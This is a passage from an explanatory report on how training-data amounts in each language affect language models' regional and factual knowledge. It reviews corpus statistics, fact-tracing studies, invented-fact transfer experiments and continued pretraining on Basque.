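Exams and quizzes show which questions a model gets wrong. To find out whether missing training text is the reason, researchers need to know what the model was trained on, which most developers don't publish. A few do, and open collections of web text give a rough idea of how much text a developer could have gathered in each language.

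### How much text each language has

A team from EPFL and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, built *FineWeb2* from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, dating from 2013 to April 2024. They removed adult sites and set aside the roughly 40% of documents that a program classified as English. They then processed the rest in four steps:

1. They ran a language identifier, a program that guesses the language of a text and gives a confidence score, and deleted documents that scored below a threshold set for each language. For Swahili, the threshold that worked best removed almost 65% of the documents.
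2. They deleted near-duplicates.
3. They deleted documents that looked like menus, gibberish or endless repetition, for example because they contained fewer than two of the language's most common words.
4. For many languages with little text, they also deleted documents that had none of the words typical of that language and rare in others, unless the web address pointed to the language.

The result is 20 terabytes of text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Russian has 589 billion words, Armenian 0.63 billion and Central Kurdish, the 80th-largest collection, 0.24 billion. Only 203 collections have 10,000 documents or more, and 642 have 100 or fewer.

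The table compares some of these amounts with the scores of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model on INCLUDE-2.0. Google does not publish Gemini's training data, so FineWeb2 only indicates how much web text was available.

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, questions in the original language |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 74.6 billion | 90.3% |
| Turkish | 41.9 billion | 94.3% |
| Hebrew | 8.5 billion | 79.8% |
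| Nepali | 1.6 billion | 90.5% |
| Galician | 1.2 billion | 31.7% |
| Gujarati | 0.9 billion | 92.2% |
| Kannada | 0.7 billion | 78.2% |

Gemini did slightly better in Gujarati than in Dutch, which has 80 times as much text. Among languages with at least several hundred million words, the amount of text is a poor predictor of the score, probably because the exams differ so much. Gemini scored much lower, between 23.3% and 56.0%, on nine languages outside FineWeb2's 80 largest collections, including Oromo, Ewe and Maithili.

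A model may therefore need some minimum amount of text in a language, with more text helping less after that. But Romanou and colleagues list individual scores for only 20 languages, those where the ranking of models was most or least like the overall ranking, so the comparison leaves out most languages in the middle.

### What "absent from pre-training" can mean

The number of languages developers list for their models has grown quickly. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 232 papers, lists 70 languages for Cohere's Tiny Aya and 140 for Google's Gemma 3n. Alibaba now lists 201 for Qwen 3.5. Apertus, an open model from a group of Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, was trained on 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

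These numbers are hard to compare. The Apertus team included every language in FineWeb2, even those with only a handful of documents. A developer that lists 70 languages may well have trained on small amounts of text in several hundred others. Most developers don't publish their data, so outsiders can't check.

Even with access to a corpus, researchers need to know which language each document is in. FineWeb2 found that text in a large language can make up more than 90% of the text collected for a smaller, closely related one. Before the last filtering step, roughly a third of the languages had a contamination score above 10%. In an audit of three languages, that step made the language labels more accurate, by almost 30% in some cases.

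The finished corpus still appears to contain text labeled with the wrong language. Middle High German, which people stopped speaking around 1500, has 506 million words, nearly as many as Swahili (570 million). Much of the Middle High German text is probably misidentified. Bosnian has more than three times as many documents as Croatian. The two are nearly identical in writing and Croatia has more people, so a lot of the "Bosnian" text is probably Croatian.

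In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight popular language identifiers on web text in 109 languages, which more than 80 volunteers had labelled line by line. No identifier did well on every kind of text, and the usual tests, which use clean, edited text, overestimated accuracy on web pages for many languages.

One cause is that language identifiers often learn smaller languages from religious texts, because little else is available, and then tend to pick out religious text from the web. This may partly explain why so many small collections in FineWeb2 consist mostly of Bible pages. It could matter a lot for regional knowledge, because an identifier trained on religious texts may label a forum thread about wedding food as another language or as noise.

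CommonLID probably understates the problem. The volunteers labelled only pages that an existing identifier had assigned to their language, so the benchmark contains no text that every identifier missed. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues accepted this because speakers of small languages could not realistically search random web pages for text in their language. Some labels also depend on how languages are defined. When several volunteers labelled the same line, they disagreed 3.2% of the time, and more than half of those disagreements were about which kind of Arabic it was.

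Corpora can also contain text they were meant to exclude. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, examined six corpora used to train early English models such as BERT, RoBERTa and T5. They estimated that each contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. This was less than 1% of the text in each corpus, but some remained even in a corpus whose builders had filtered out non-English pages with a classifier. Of the 200 lines flagged as non-English that they read from each corpus, most were entirely in another language, although in one corpus a quarter contained only English, often snippets of dialogue.

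Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested the models in about 50 languages. RoBERTa was better at labelling parts of speech in languages that had more text in its corpus (correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 for its two sizes). Similarity to English mattered less. For T5 the correlation with the amount of text was only 0.13, which they attributed partly to a tokenizer that could not represent some scripts. They concluded that controlling which languages a model trains on is "nearly impossible" at this scale. But labelling nouns and verbs takes far less text than learning a country's history, so text included by accident may help a model read a language without teaching it much about the places where it is spoken.

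"Absent" can therefore mean several things. For Shona, the developer may not have listed the language, which is all we can learn from the undeclared groups in the first INCLUDE. The data may contain no Shona text, which we could confirm only by searching it with a language identifier that may work poorly on Shona. The data may contain Shona text that never mentions marriage customs. Or it may not describe these customs in any language, and only then can we be sure that the model did not learn them in pre-training.

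### Frequent facts and recalled facts

Searchable corpora let researchers count how often a fact appears and compare that count with whether a model knows the fact. Working in English, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023) that models answer a question correctly more often when more pre-training documents are relevant to it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, did the same in 12 languages. They used OLMo-7B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI trained on Dolma, a public, mostly English corpus. They asked the model for 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in each language. They measured each fact's frequency by counting the documents that contain both the subject and the answer ("France" and "Paris").

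The model was more likely to recall more frequent facts. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of a correct answer was 0.95 after 125 billion tokens of training and 0.93 after about 1.7 trillion, the end of the period studied. A mostly English corpus can also contain a lot of text in other languages. For instance, some Russian facts appeared in more than 1,000 documents each, and the model recalled those almost perfectly.

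Predicting individual facts is harder. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the threshold number of documents that best separated the facts the model knew from those it didn't. This threshold classified 84% of the facts correctly in Greek and 60% in Spanish. In English it classified 82% correctly, but the model knew about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting that the model knew the fact would have done nearly as well.

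In the seven languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, almost all of the rule's mistakes were facts that the model knew even though they were rare in that language. There were 190 such facts in Greek and 330 in Russian. Liu and colleagues attribute this knowledge mainly to transfer from English, where the facts were common. They found that the transfer was limited and mostly involved facts about named entities.

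These results have two limitations as an explanation of regional knowledge. First, names often have the same spelling in English, French and Spanish, so the counts for each of these languages include text in the others, although Liu and colleagues checked this and report that their findings hold. Second, the study doesn't distinguish local facts from others. English text covers a fact like the capital of France well, so a model can make up for a lack of Greek text, but it could not do so for a fact that only Greek sources mention.

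### Tracing food and clothing to documents

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, looked at what a model says about cultures when it isn't asked for a specific fact. They also used OLMo-7B and Dolma, and developed a method called MEMOed to decide whether the model had memorised a link between a culture and a dish or garment:

1. They had the model complete English sentences about what a neighbour from a given culture probably eats or wears, 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. Another model extracted the dishes and garments.
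2. For each pairing of an item with a culture, such as miso soup with Japan, they searched Dolma for documents that mention both. A document counts as evidence if the two names are within 2,048 tokens of each other and it mentions the culture at least as often as all other cultures combined. It also counts if it mentions the culture at least half as often as the others and the names are no more than two sentences apart.
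3. They divided the number of these documents by the number of all documents that mention the item. The result is the culture's *contribution score* for that item.
4. They compared the scores of all the cultures for which the model had produced the item. If one culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, the item counted as memorised for that culture. If the model had produced the item for five cultures or fewer, they chose the culture with the highest score, provided it was above 1/110.

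By this definition, the model had memorised 46% of the 2,370 different dishes it named for at least one culture, and 26% of the 1,002 garments. Cultures that appear in more documents had more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Of the 110 cultures, 97 had at least one memorised dish, but only 45 had at least one memorised garment.

Memorised items made up only 4.1% of the answers about food and 0.8% of those about clothing on average, though they made up 42.2% of the food answers for Mexico and none for Trinidad. Items that the model produced for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts, accounted for 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers. Nearly all of these common garments appeared at least 1,000 times more often in Dolma than the memorised ones.

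For rarely mentioned cultures, the model also gave more dishes that belong to other cultures. The misplaced items mostly came from cultures that Dolma mentions often. For example, the model gave the kimono for South Korea. This looks like the mistake in the komuz example, where a model with too little information gives a better-known answer.

Some of the "borrowing" is an artefact of the method, though. Biryani counts as memorised for India, so when the model names it for Pakistan, Li and colleagues treat it as a generalisation, even though people eat it there too. The test in step 4 is designed to find items that belong to one culture much more than to the others, so it works poorly for dishes that several countries share.

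An item that the model named for exactly six or seven cultures can also never count as memorised, however strongly it is associated with one of them in Dolma. The highest of *n* scores can't be more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above their average, which is 2.24 for six cultures and 2.45 for seven, both too low to pass.

As a check, people born in eight of the countries and living in the United States judged whether items were typical of their culture. Their judgments agreed fairly well with MEMOed's results for clothing (an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well for food (0.67). Some disagreements were reasonable, such as when MEMOed linked business suits to Japan, where people wear them although they are not distinctively Japanese.

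The experiment measures what OLMo-7B is likely to mention, not everything it has learned. The model may be able to name several Trinidadian dishes and still answer "chicken", which is rarely wrong. The experiment also used only English prompts and one model, which is now old. It does show that a model can be trained on text about a culture and seldom use it in its answers, which a multiple-choice quiz would miss.

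### Apertus: 1,811 languages and a low score

Apertus did badly on INCLUDE-2.0, although its pre-training data covers far more languages than any other model's and is about 40% non-English. That data is also public, so Apertus seems well suited to testing the missing-text explanation. The table compares its two sizes with Gemma 3 27B, whose data Google has not published.

| Model | All questions, original language | Region-agnostic, original language | Region-agnostic, English | Region-embedded, original language | Region-embedded, English |
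|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.9% | 65.2% | 69.2% | 46.9% | 45.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 38.5% | 41.4% | 50.6% | 32.2% | 32.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 38.0% | 39.7% | 48.9% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

After correction for guessing, Apertus 70B could answer 18% of all the questions and Gemma 47%. Much of this gap is unrelated to regional knowledge or small languages, since Apertus also trailed Gemma on region-agnostic questions in English, with corrected scores of 34% and 59%. But Apertus lost more than Gemma when questions were in their original language. Its corrected score on region-agnostic questions fell to 22%, while Gemma's fell to 54%.

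Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus on languages roughly in the proportions in which they appear on the web, so most of the non-English text is in a few large languages. For all but the 20 largest languages, they used a random third of FineWeb2's text for most of the training and a random tenth towards the end. A third of the Armenian collection is about 210 million words, a tiny part of the 15 trillion training tokens. Miranda and colleagues warn that adding languages leaves less of a model's capacity for each one, especially in small models. This could explain why Apertus reads many languages poorly, but not its low scores in English.

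*Quality of the text.* For the 20 largest languages, the team kept only the documents that a classifier rated most structured and informative, at first the top third and later the top tenth. For the other languages, the team sampled documents at random. It applied only FineWeb2's basic filters to them, because available text drops off quickly beyond the largest languages. The text in these languages probably contains a smaller share of the encyclopedic material that exams draw on.

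The team also removed text from sites that had opted out of AI training, about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. Sites that opt out could be unusually informative, but these shares are probably too small to explain a gap of 20 points. The training method used to prevent Apertus from reproducing text word for word is also an unlikely explanation. It ignores about 2% of the tokens, and the team reports that it did not hurt performance on other tasks, although it might matter for a fact that appears only a few times.

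The two sizes of Apertus scored almost the same, even though the larger has almost nine times as many weights. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, scored 19.8 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B. A larger model trained on nearly the same data should have learned more of it, so post-training may have held both Apertus models back.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also report that the Apertus base models are the strongest fully open models on multilingual benchmarks and sometimes beat models with undisclosed data. INCLUDE-2.0 tested only the post-trained versions. Post-training covered 149 languages, many more than usual, but how its quality affected these scores is unknown.

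*Reading the answers.* Format errors could account for part of the gap between Apertus and Gemma, but they seem unlikely to account for all of it. They would have to make up more than a third of Apertus's replies, assuming that it answered the rest as well as Gemma did, and the program that reads the answers accepts a bare letter. Letting Apertus 70B reason at length made little difference. Its score on region-specific questions went from 38.3% to 39.6% in the original languages and from 40.8% to 39.7% in English.

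Poor test conditions are not an obvious explanation either, since several people who built INCLUDE-2.0 also worked on Apertus. The most useful next step would be to score the base models on the same questions by comparing the probabilities they assign to the four options. The cause would be post-training or the answer format if the base models did much better, and pre-training if they did not.

For now, Apertus is good evidence that a little text in a language is not enough for a model to do well on exams in that language. It provides much less evidence about whether Gemma does better because it was trained on more text about the regions in question.

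### What the counts leave open

None of the studies described so far, including the first INCLUDE, compares one model's region-specific and region-agnostic scores across languages with different amounts of training text. Liu and colleagues counted documents but did not label facts as local. Li and colleagues had no culture-neutral questions for comparison. Romanou and colleagues labelled questions as region-specific or region-agnostic but did not count documents.

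Researchers could now combine Apertus's public training data with the labels in INCLUDE-2.0. But Apertus 70B scored only 32.2% on region-embedded questions, which leaves little room for its score to be lower in languages with less text. A stronger model with public training data would be a better choice.

Even a clear correlation would not show that frequency is the cause. Facts that appear in many documents also tend to concern famous subjects. A model can learn more about these subjects from related text, in more languages, and can more easily rule out wrong answers about them. Languages with a lot of text also tend to have better tokenizers, more post-training data and more published exams that could have leaked into the training data, any of which could raise scores.

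A count of documents that name both the subject and the answer of a fact probably misses some of the text from which a model learns that fact. In the Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues, sentences that mentioned only the subject also helped the model.

MEMOed has a different problem, because its definition of "memorised" depends on how many documents mention a culture. The more often Dolma mentions Mexico, the more documents will name both Mexico and a given dish, and the higher Mexico's contribution score will be. Mentions and memorised items would therefore correlate to some extent even if the model's answers were unrelated to frequency.

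To show that frequency matters in itself, researchers have to change how often a model sees a fact and keep everything else the same.

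## Training experiments with invented facts

Some researchers control how often a fact appears in a model's training text by inventing the fact and adding it themselves. No web page mentioned Arqous, a spice made from celery stalks, before one team invented it. A model that correctly answers a question about Arqous must have either learned the answer from the sentences the team added or guessed it. The team also chose how many sentences to add in each language. If two groups of invented facts are equally hard and differ only in these numbers, any difference in how well the model knows them must come from the numbers.

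Oji and colleagues came close to this kind of experiment by deleting real facts from Persian text, but they could not choose how often the English text mentioned each fact.

### 2,048 facts in two languages

The fact about Arqous is one of 2,048 invented facts in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev and colleagues, 2026). Others concern companies, podcasts and tools. For each fact, a language model wrote 200 to 300 short texts in each language, such as adverts, news items and forum replies. The team spelled the invented names in each language's own script, so an Arabic name shares no tokens with its English form.

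The facts were in 16 groups of 128. Each group had a different combination of exposures in two languages, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in each. For example, one group appeared 1,000 times in English and never in Arabic, and another appeared 20 times in English and 100 times in Arabic. After training, the model answered five four-option questions about each fact in each language. The team compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, so format errors could not affect the results.

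The smaller model had 360 million weights and trained on about 7.2 billion tokens. The larger one had 7 billion weights and trained on about 140 billion tokens. Half of the tokens were English and half Arabic. The Arabic text was machine-translated from English web pages, but no page appeared in both languages. The team repeated the main small-model experiments with Russian, using pages that people had written in Russian.

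### What an exposure in another language is worth

Gaber and colleagues fitted a linear regression over all the facts, separately for the questions in each language:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × (exposures in the language of the question) + *c* × (exposures in the other language) + error

Here *b* is the accuracy that one more exposure in the same language adds, and *c* is the accuracy that one more exposure in the other language adds. The score is 100 × *c*/*b*, averaged over the two directions. It is 100% when exposures in either language help equally and 0% when exposures in the other language add no accuracy.

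For English questions in the small English–Arabic model, *b* was 0.00049 and *c* was 0.0000031. So 1,000 English exposures raised accuracy by about 49 percentage points, and 1,000 Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3. The score in this direction was 0.64%, and the average of both directions was 0.9%.

| Model | Score | Exposures in the other language worth one in the language of the question |
|---|---|---|
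| English and Arabic, 360 million weights | 0.9% | about 110 |
| English and Russian, 360 million weights | 1.9% | about 53 |
| English and Arabic, 7 billion weights | 5.9% | about 17 |

Suppose that English pages state 200 times that the komuz has three strings and Kyrgyz pages never do. If Kyrgyz behaved like Arabic in the small model, those 200 sentences would help with a Kyrgyz question about as much as two Kyrgyz sentences would. This is the most extreme form of the recall failure described earlier, and the experiment shows that it can arise in pre-training alone.

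The exchange rates are much less certain than they look. The 95% interval for the 0.9% runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so the true rate could be about 14 to one, or exposures in the other language might not help at all. The interval reflects only the choice of facts, since every score comes from a single training run. The difference between the small and the large model is also uncertain. Gaber and colleagues say that scale reduces the problem, but they warn against interpreting differences of a few points.

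The rates also depend on the assumption that every exposure adds the same amount to accuracy, which is clearly false. In models trained on one language, accuracy rose quickly over about the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Gaber and colleagues tried a second formula, in which accuracy grows with the logarithm of the exposures and each exposure in the other language counts as a fraction of one in the language of the question. It fitted the results better, and the fraction was even smaller, at 0.15% for the small English–Arabic model and 0.09% for the large one. By this estimate, the larger model was no better at sharing facts between languages. They still prefer the linear formula, because the parameters of the second can compensate for one another, which makes the fraction hard to estimate precisely.

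At a fraction of 0.15%, 1,000 English exposures count as much as 1.5 Arabic ones. The first few exposures matter most on a logarithmic curve, so by the same formula, a fact that appeared 1,000 times in English and never in Arabic would still get about 13% of the accuracy gain from 1,000 Arabic exposures. Under both formulas, a model learns a fact far better from text in the language of the question, but it would be a mistake to apply the "110 to one" ratio to a real corpus.

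### Two copies of English

Arabic and English differ in script, grammar and vocabulary, and any of these differences could stop a model from using facts learned in one language in the other. To test whether separate tokens alone are enough to cause this, Gaber and colleagues trained a model on English and a second copy of English. The tokenizer split both copies the same way, but every token had a different number in the second copy. "Spice" might be token 500 in the first copy and token 66,036 in the second, with nothing in the numbers to link the two.

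The score was −2.6%, and −1.5% for the larger model. Negative scores here are noise around zero. The score was −0.1% even when the two copies contained the same documents apart from the invented facts. The model had learned much the same structure for each copy, since a simple mathematical transformation could line up many of the matching words, but training alone had not lined them up.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, had earlier used the same method with up to eight copies of English and models of up to about a billion weights. With more copies, models needed more training to predict text equally well, up to five times as much in one example with eight copies. They also added "translation" examples that gave the same passage in two copies. The models soon translated almost perfectly, but with a few copies this did not improve their predictions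 on other text. With eight copies it did, though the billion-weight model improved only when at least half of the data consisted of translation pairs.

Gaber and colleagues then made the two copies partly share their tokens. A model stores each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 960 entries in the small model. In some runs, the team tied some of these entries so that matching tokens in the two copies always had the same values there. In other runs, the copies shared some tokens completely and had separate versions of the rest.

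| What the two copies of English shared | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −2.6% |
| 20% of each embedding | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding | 82.7% |
| 90% of each embedding | 95.8% |
| The most frequent 0.5% of tokens | 43.1% |
| The most frequent 2% of tokens | 59.9% |
| Only the starting values of the embeddings | 78.6% |

Sharing a few common tokens was surprisingly effective. The most frequent 2% of tokens make up half of all text, and the shared tokens' coverage of the text matters more than their number. With 8% of the tokens shared, the score was 66.9% when the shared tokens covered 69% of the text and 51.7% when they covered 47%.

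In the run in the last row, matching tokens started with identical embeddings but could drift apart during training, and the score stayed well short of 100%. Howe and Wingate had found that starting with identical embeddings removed the whole penalty for having several copies. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a model can predict text well without sharing facts. With real languages, Gaber and colleagues found that their small English–Arabic model predicted English slightly better than a model trained on only the English half of the text, although almost no facts had transferred between the languages.

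Shared tokens may also be part of the reason why models in the first INCLUDE did better in undeclared languages with a familiar script.

### Writing Arabic with English tokens

If separate tokens keep a model from sharing facts between Arabic and English, giving both languages the same tokens should help. Gaber and colleagues tried this with a method they call word-wise translation. They replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary of about 11 million entries, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. When several Arabic words had the same English equivalent, they added a number, as in "dog1", so that a program could turn the text back into Arabic before users saw it.

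In the small model, the score rose from 0.9% to 12.6%, or about eight exposures for one. In the large model it rose from 5.9% to 12.5%, and for Russian from 1.9% to 23.3%. These improvements are more reliable than the individual scores because much of the noise affects the models with and without translation equally. For the small English–Arabic model, the 95% interval for the gain is 7.5 to 16.1 points. With the logarithmic formula, the gain is about threefold (from 0.15% to 0.49%) instead of fourteenfold.

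Facts transferred better from Arabic to English (17.9%) than from English to Arabic (7.3%). The second figure matters more for people who ask questions in Arabic, and it means that about 14 exposures to a fact in English had the same effect as one in Arabic.

It also mattered that the shared tokens had the same meaning. When the team shuffled the dictionary so that each Arabic word was paired with the wrong English word, the score fell to 3.0%. Spelling Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave a score of −0.3%.

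Three other attempts failed:

- Swapping random words for their translations while leaving the rest of the page alone never scored above 2.2% in nine different set-ups. The same method scored 71.8% with two copies of English, where every swap is a perfect translation.
- Adding a training objective that pushes the model to process matching passages in the two languages alike scored 2.5% at best.
- Replacing only the Arabic words that match a single English token scored 1.6%. These tokens made up about a third of the Arabic text.

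Word-wise translation also has drawbacks: the converted Arabic takes about 30% more tokens, and the developer has to choose the output language in advance. A milder version that ties 99% of each embedding keeps the two languages distinct and scored 10.5%.

With complete sharing, the two copies of English would score 100% by definition, while Arabic reached 12.6%. Gaber and colleagues conclude that separate tokens are a fundamental barrier but not the only one. They attribute the rest of the gap to their imperfect dictionary and to differences between the languages that it cannot remove. The claim that transfer requires shared tokens therefore needs qualifying. Sharing tokens made transfer much easier but left most of the gap, and facts also transferred between copies of English whose separate tokens shared only their starting values.

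### Experiments in which facts did cross

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) found far more transfer between languages than Gaber and colleagues did. They trained tiny models of about 2 million weights only on the birth and death dates and places of invented people. The two "languages" were two sets of sentence templates with no words in common. All the models learned to recall the facts almost perfectly in the language in which those facts appeared during training. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the training data.

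A model trained with 30% of its facts in both languages eventually had perfect recall in each language of the facts that had appeared only in the other, while a model trained with 8% did not. Blum and colleagues argue that a model stores facts separately by language when the language is easy to recognise and helps predict the answer.

They tested the second condition by changing how often each city or year appeared in each language. In one version, they added new people until every answer was equally common in both languages. In another, they added the same people in the language where their answers were already more common. The share of facts stated in both languages did not change, but facts transferred less well between languages in the second version.

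This result is discouraging for regional knowledge. Armenian text mentions Armenian towns much more often than English text does, so knowing that a question is in Armenian helps a model guess the answer. If Blum and colleagues are right, the local content of a language's text helps keep the facts a model learns in that language separate from those it learns in others. This is an extrapolation, because their experiment used only invented people and two artificial languages.

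The names probably explain part of the disagreement with Gaber and colleagues. Blum and colleagues spelled people, cities and years identically in both languages, so each question's subject and answer had the same tokens in both. Gaber and colleagues prevented this for the invented names. The tiny models also saw no other text and trained on the same facts many times. Both sets of experiments agree that overlapping tokens help.

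Blum and colleagues found some support for this in real models. In four open models with three to seven billion weights, the more tokens a language shared with English, the more consistently the model tended to answer factual questions in the two languages, with an average correlation of 0.69. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) points to a different property of tokenizers, how much of the vocabulary each language gets. Giving the second language a fair share of entries, rather than too few, led models to use more of the same neurons for the same fact in both languages. The effect was clear for German, French and Arabic but weak for Chinese, and it mostly persisted between models with similar accuracy. Arabic and English use different scripts, so something other than shared tokens must also help facts transfer between languages.

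Studies probably also disagree because they differ in how many times the model sees each fact. Gaber and colleagues stopped at 1,000 exposures per language. In the Persian experiment, Oji and colleagues found that English facts barely transferred to Persian when their subjects appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text. Facts whose subjects had 100,000 to 10 million mentions transferred about half the time (46% to 51%, compared with an English-only model's 26% on all the Persian questions). Even for subjects with over a million English mentions, the model that had kept its Persian text did much better, at 82%.

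Famous facts can therefore transfer between languages through repetition alone. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that OLMo-7B could recall some facts that were rare in its non-English text, mainly because it transferred them from English. Local facts are seldom repeated that often. Oji and colleagues measured a transfer of 25.0% for questions about the Persian-speaking world, no better than the English-only model's score, compared with 41.5% for subjects famous worldwide.

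All these models are tiny by current standards, and results from frontier models look different. In INCLUDE-2.0, Gemini 3.5 Flash failed in the original language on only 9.3% of the region-specific questions it had answered correctly in English. If facts transferred between languages as poorly in Gemini as in the 360-million-weight model, Gemini would have had to learn nearly all of them separately in each language. That is possible for well-documented facts, but it may be more likely that larger models transfer more facts or reason through English to reach an answer. The experiments with invented facts did not include reasoning models, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

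### Languages with little text

None of the experiments so far tests a language that is absent from pre-training. Half of the text that Gaber and colleagues used was Arabic or Russian, so even their small model was trained on about 3.6 billion tokens in that language. FineWeb2 has 0.63 billion words of Armenian. A model trained on that little text in a language, or none, would have trouble both reading the question and finding the fact. Gaber and colleagues kept the Arabic share at 50% throughout, so their results don't show how the value of an exposure changes as that share falls.

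Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, trained on scarce text but did not use invented facts. They mixed English with a second language that made up only 2.5% of the training data. In most of the English text, they replaced as many words as they could, up to 70%, with translations from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary. The resulting text is often ungrammatical, but the aim is only to make words of both languages appear side by side. The method needs no translation system, so developers could use it for very small languages.

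The table shows average scores on general tests, such as school science and everyday reasoning, for models with 1.3 billion weights. The first four languages have plenty of text on the web, and the team used only part of it to simulate scarcity. The last four actually have little text, and the team used a different set of tests for them.

| Language | Tokens of text in the language | Mixed with ordinary English | Mixed with English after word replacement |
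|---|---|---|---|
| German | 345 million | 43.5% | 44.5% |
| French | 340 million | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| Chinese | 330 million | 47.8% | 49.0% |
| Hindi | 342 million | 38.4% | 39.6% |
| Swahili | 672 million | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Yoruba | 96 million | 40.0% | 40.7% |
| Igbo | 146 million | 61.6% | 60.4% |
| Amharic | 435 million | 42.1% | 41.6% |

The gains in the first four languages are small but consistent. English scores fell by 1.3 to 3.5 points, a drop the team mostly avoided by replacing words only in scientific text. Results in the low-resource languages are mixed. A model trained on Amharic alone scored 44.7%, better than any mixture with English. Dictionary size may partly explain the mixed results, since the German dictionary has 48,195 entries and the Swahili one has 4,197. When the team cut the German dictionary to a tenth of its size, the gains shrank.

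This seems to contradict Gaber and colleagues, who found that swapping words did not improve factual knowledge. But the tests of Sedova and colleagues don't isolate facts, and a model can also improve on them by getting better at reading German. One of their controls suggests that this happened. Replacing words everywhere except in scientific text improved the German science scores at least as much as replacing them in scientific text. Sedova and colleagues interpret this as indirect knowledge transfer, but it could equally mean that the model had seen more German words in context. In either case, the tests are translated from English, so they provide almost no evidence about regional knowledge.

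The best evidence on how models learn new facts in truly low-resource languages comes from experiments on models that had already been trained. For *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) invented 100 questions and answers about a future world, such as how people will track their health in 2048. They taught these to GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning, a form of post-training that continues training on a small set of examples. They used 17 languages, seven of them low-resource, such as Zulu, Welsh and Turkmen.

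After learning the facts in English, GPT-4o-mini answered 97% of the questions correctly in English and 19% in Zulu. When it learned the facts in a low-resource language and was tested in that same language, it did much better, with accuracy levelling off at around 80%. The low Zulu score is therefore probably due mostly to a failure to transfer the facts from English, and only partly to trouble understanding the questions.

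Learning was also slower in low-resource languages, where GPT-4o-mini needed about eight passes through the material to reach 80%, compared with about three in high-resource languages. Pre-training data in low-resource languages contains fewer sentences stating each local fact, and if pre-training works similarly, the model also learns less from each sentence.

Wang and colleagues also trained the models on contradictory answers in two languages. When the English and Turkmen answers conflicted, GPT-4o-mini gave the English one 90% of the time when asked in Danish. A false claim in English text could override a correct local fact in the same way. But fine-tuning on 100 question-and-answer pairs is very different from pre-training on billions of sentences, and OpenAI does not disclose how much Zulu or Turkmen text was in the model's pre-training data.

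## Adding local text or search to a model

If a model does badly on questions about a region because its training text contained too little about it, adding text about the region should help. To add a language, developers usually continue pre-training an existing model on text in that language rather than repeating all of pre-training. Miranda and colleagues describe this as the common approach for regional models, such as those for Japanese and the languages of Southeast Asia. Developers can also let the model search the web for answers without changing its weights.

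### Basque trivia before and after Basque text

*BERTAQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) measured how continued pre-training affects a model's local knowledge. It uses 4,756 trivia questions written in Basque, a language of northern Spain and southwestern France. Of these, 2,364 are local, such as where the pelota champion Julian Retegi was born, and 2,392 are global, such as who wrote the music for the James Bond films. Both sets share the same source and the same eight categories. Professional translators translated the questions into English and dropped those that only make sense in Basque. Each question has three options, so random guessing would score 33.3%.

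The team compared Meta's Llama 2, trained mainly on English text, with Latxa, a set of models made by continuing Llama 2's pre-training on Basque text. Latxa's developers used all the public Basque text that met a minimum quality standard, and news made up the largest part.

| Model | Local, asked in English | Global, asked in English | Local, asked in Basque | Global, asked in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
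| Llama 2 7B | 41.5% | 64.3% | 34.9% | 37.1% |
| Latxa 7B | 47.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.6% | 70.4% | 34.1% | 43.8% |
| Latxa 13B | 56.6% | 67.5% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 49.2% | 77.7% | 37.4% | 54.2% |
| Latxa 70B | 62.6% | 73.6% | 64.9% | 72.2% |

The Basque training raised the 70B model's score on local questions in English by 13.5 points, the 13B model's by 13.0 and the 7B model's by 6.2. After correction for guessing, the 70B model could answer about 24% of these questions before the training and 44% afterwards.

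This is much closer to causal evidence than a comparison of benchmarks or of models from different companies, because the same model answered the same questions before and after, and the main change was the Basque text. Llama 2 could already read English, so better reading cannot explain the gain in English. A general improvement at answering questions cannot explain it either, since scores on the global questions fell. Oji and colleagues did roughly the reverse experiment, removing local sentences from Persian text, and saw knowledge drop.

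Unlike Oji and colleagues, Etxaniz and colleagues had no comparison model trained on Basque text without the local facts. Some of the gain could come from greater familiarity with Basque names, which helps to rule out wrong options. The training text could also have included some of the quiz. The team searched Google for the exact wording of some questions, found nothing, and considers exposure very unlikely. But the questions' source websites had gone offline, so a search in 2024 would not reveal an older copy in a web archive.

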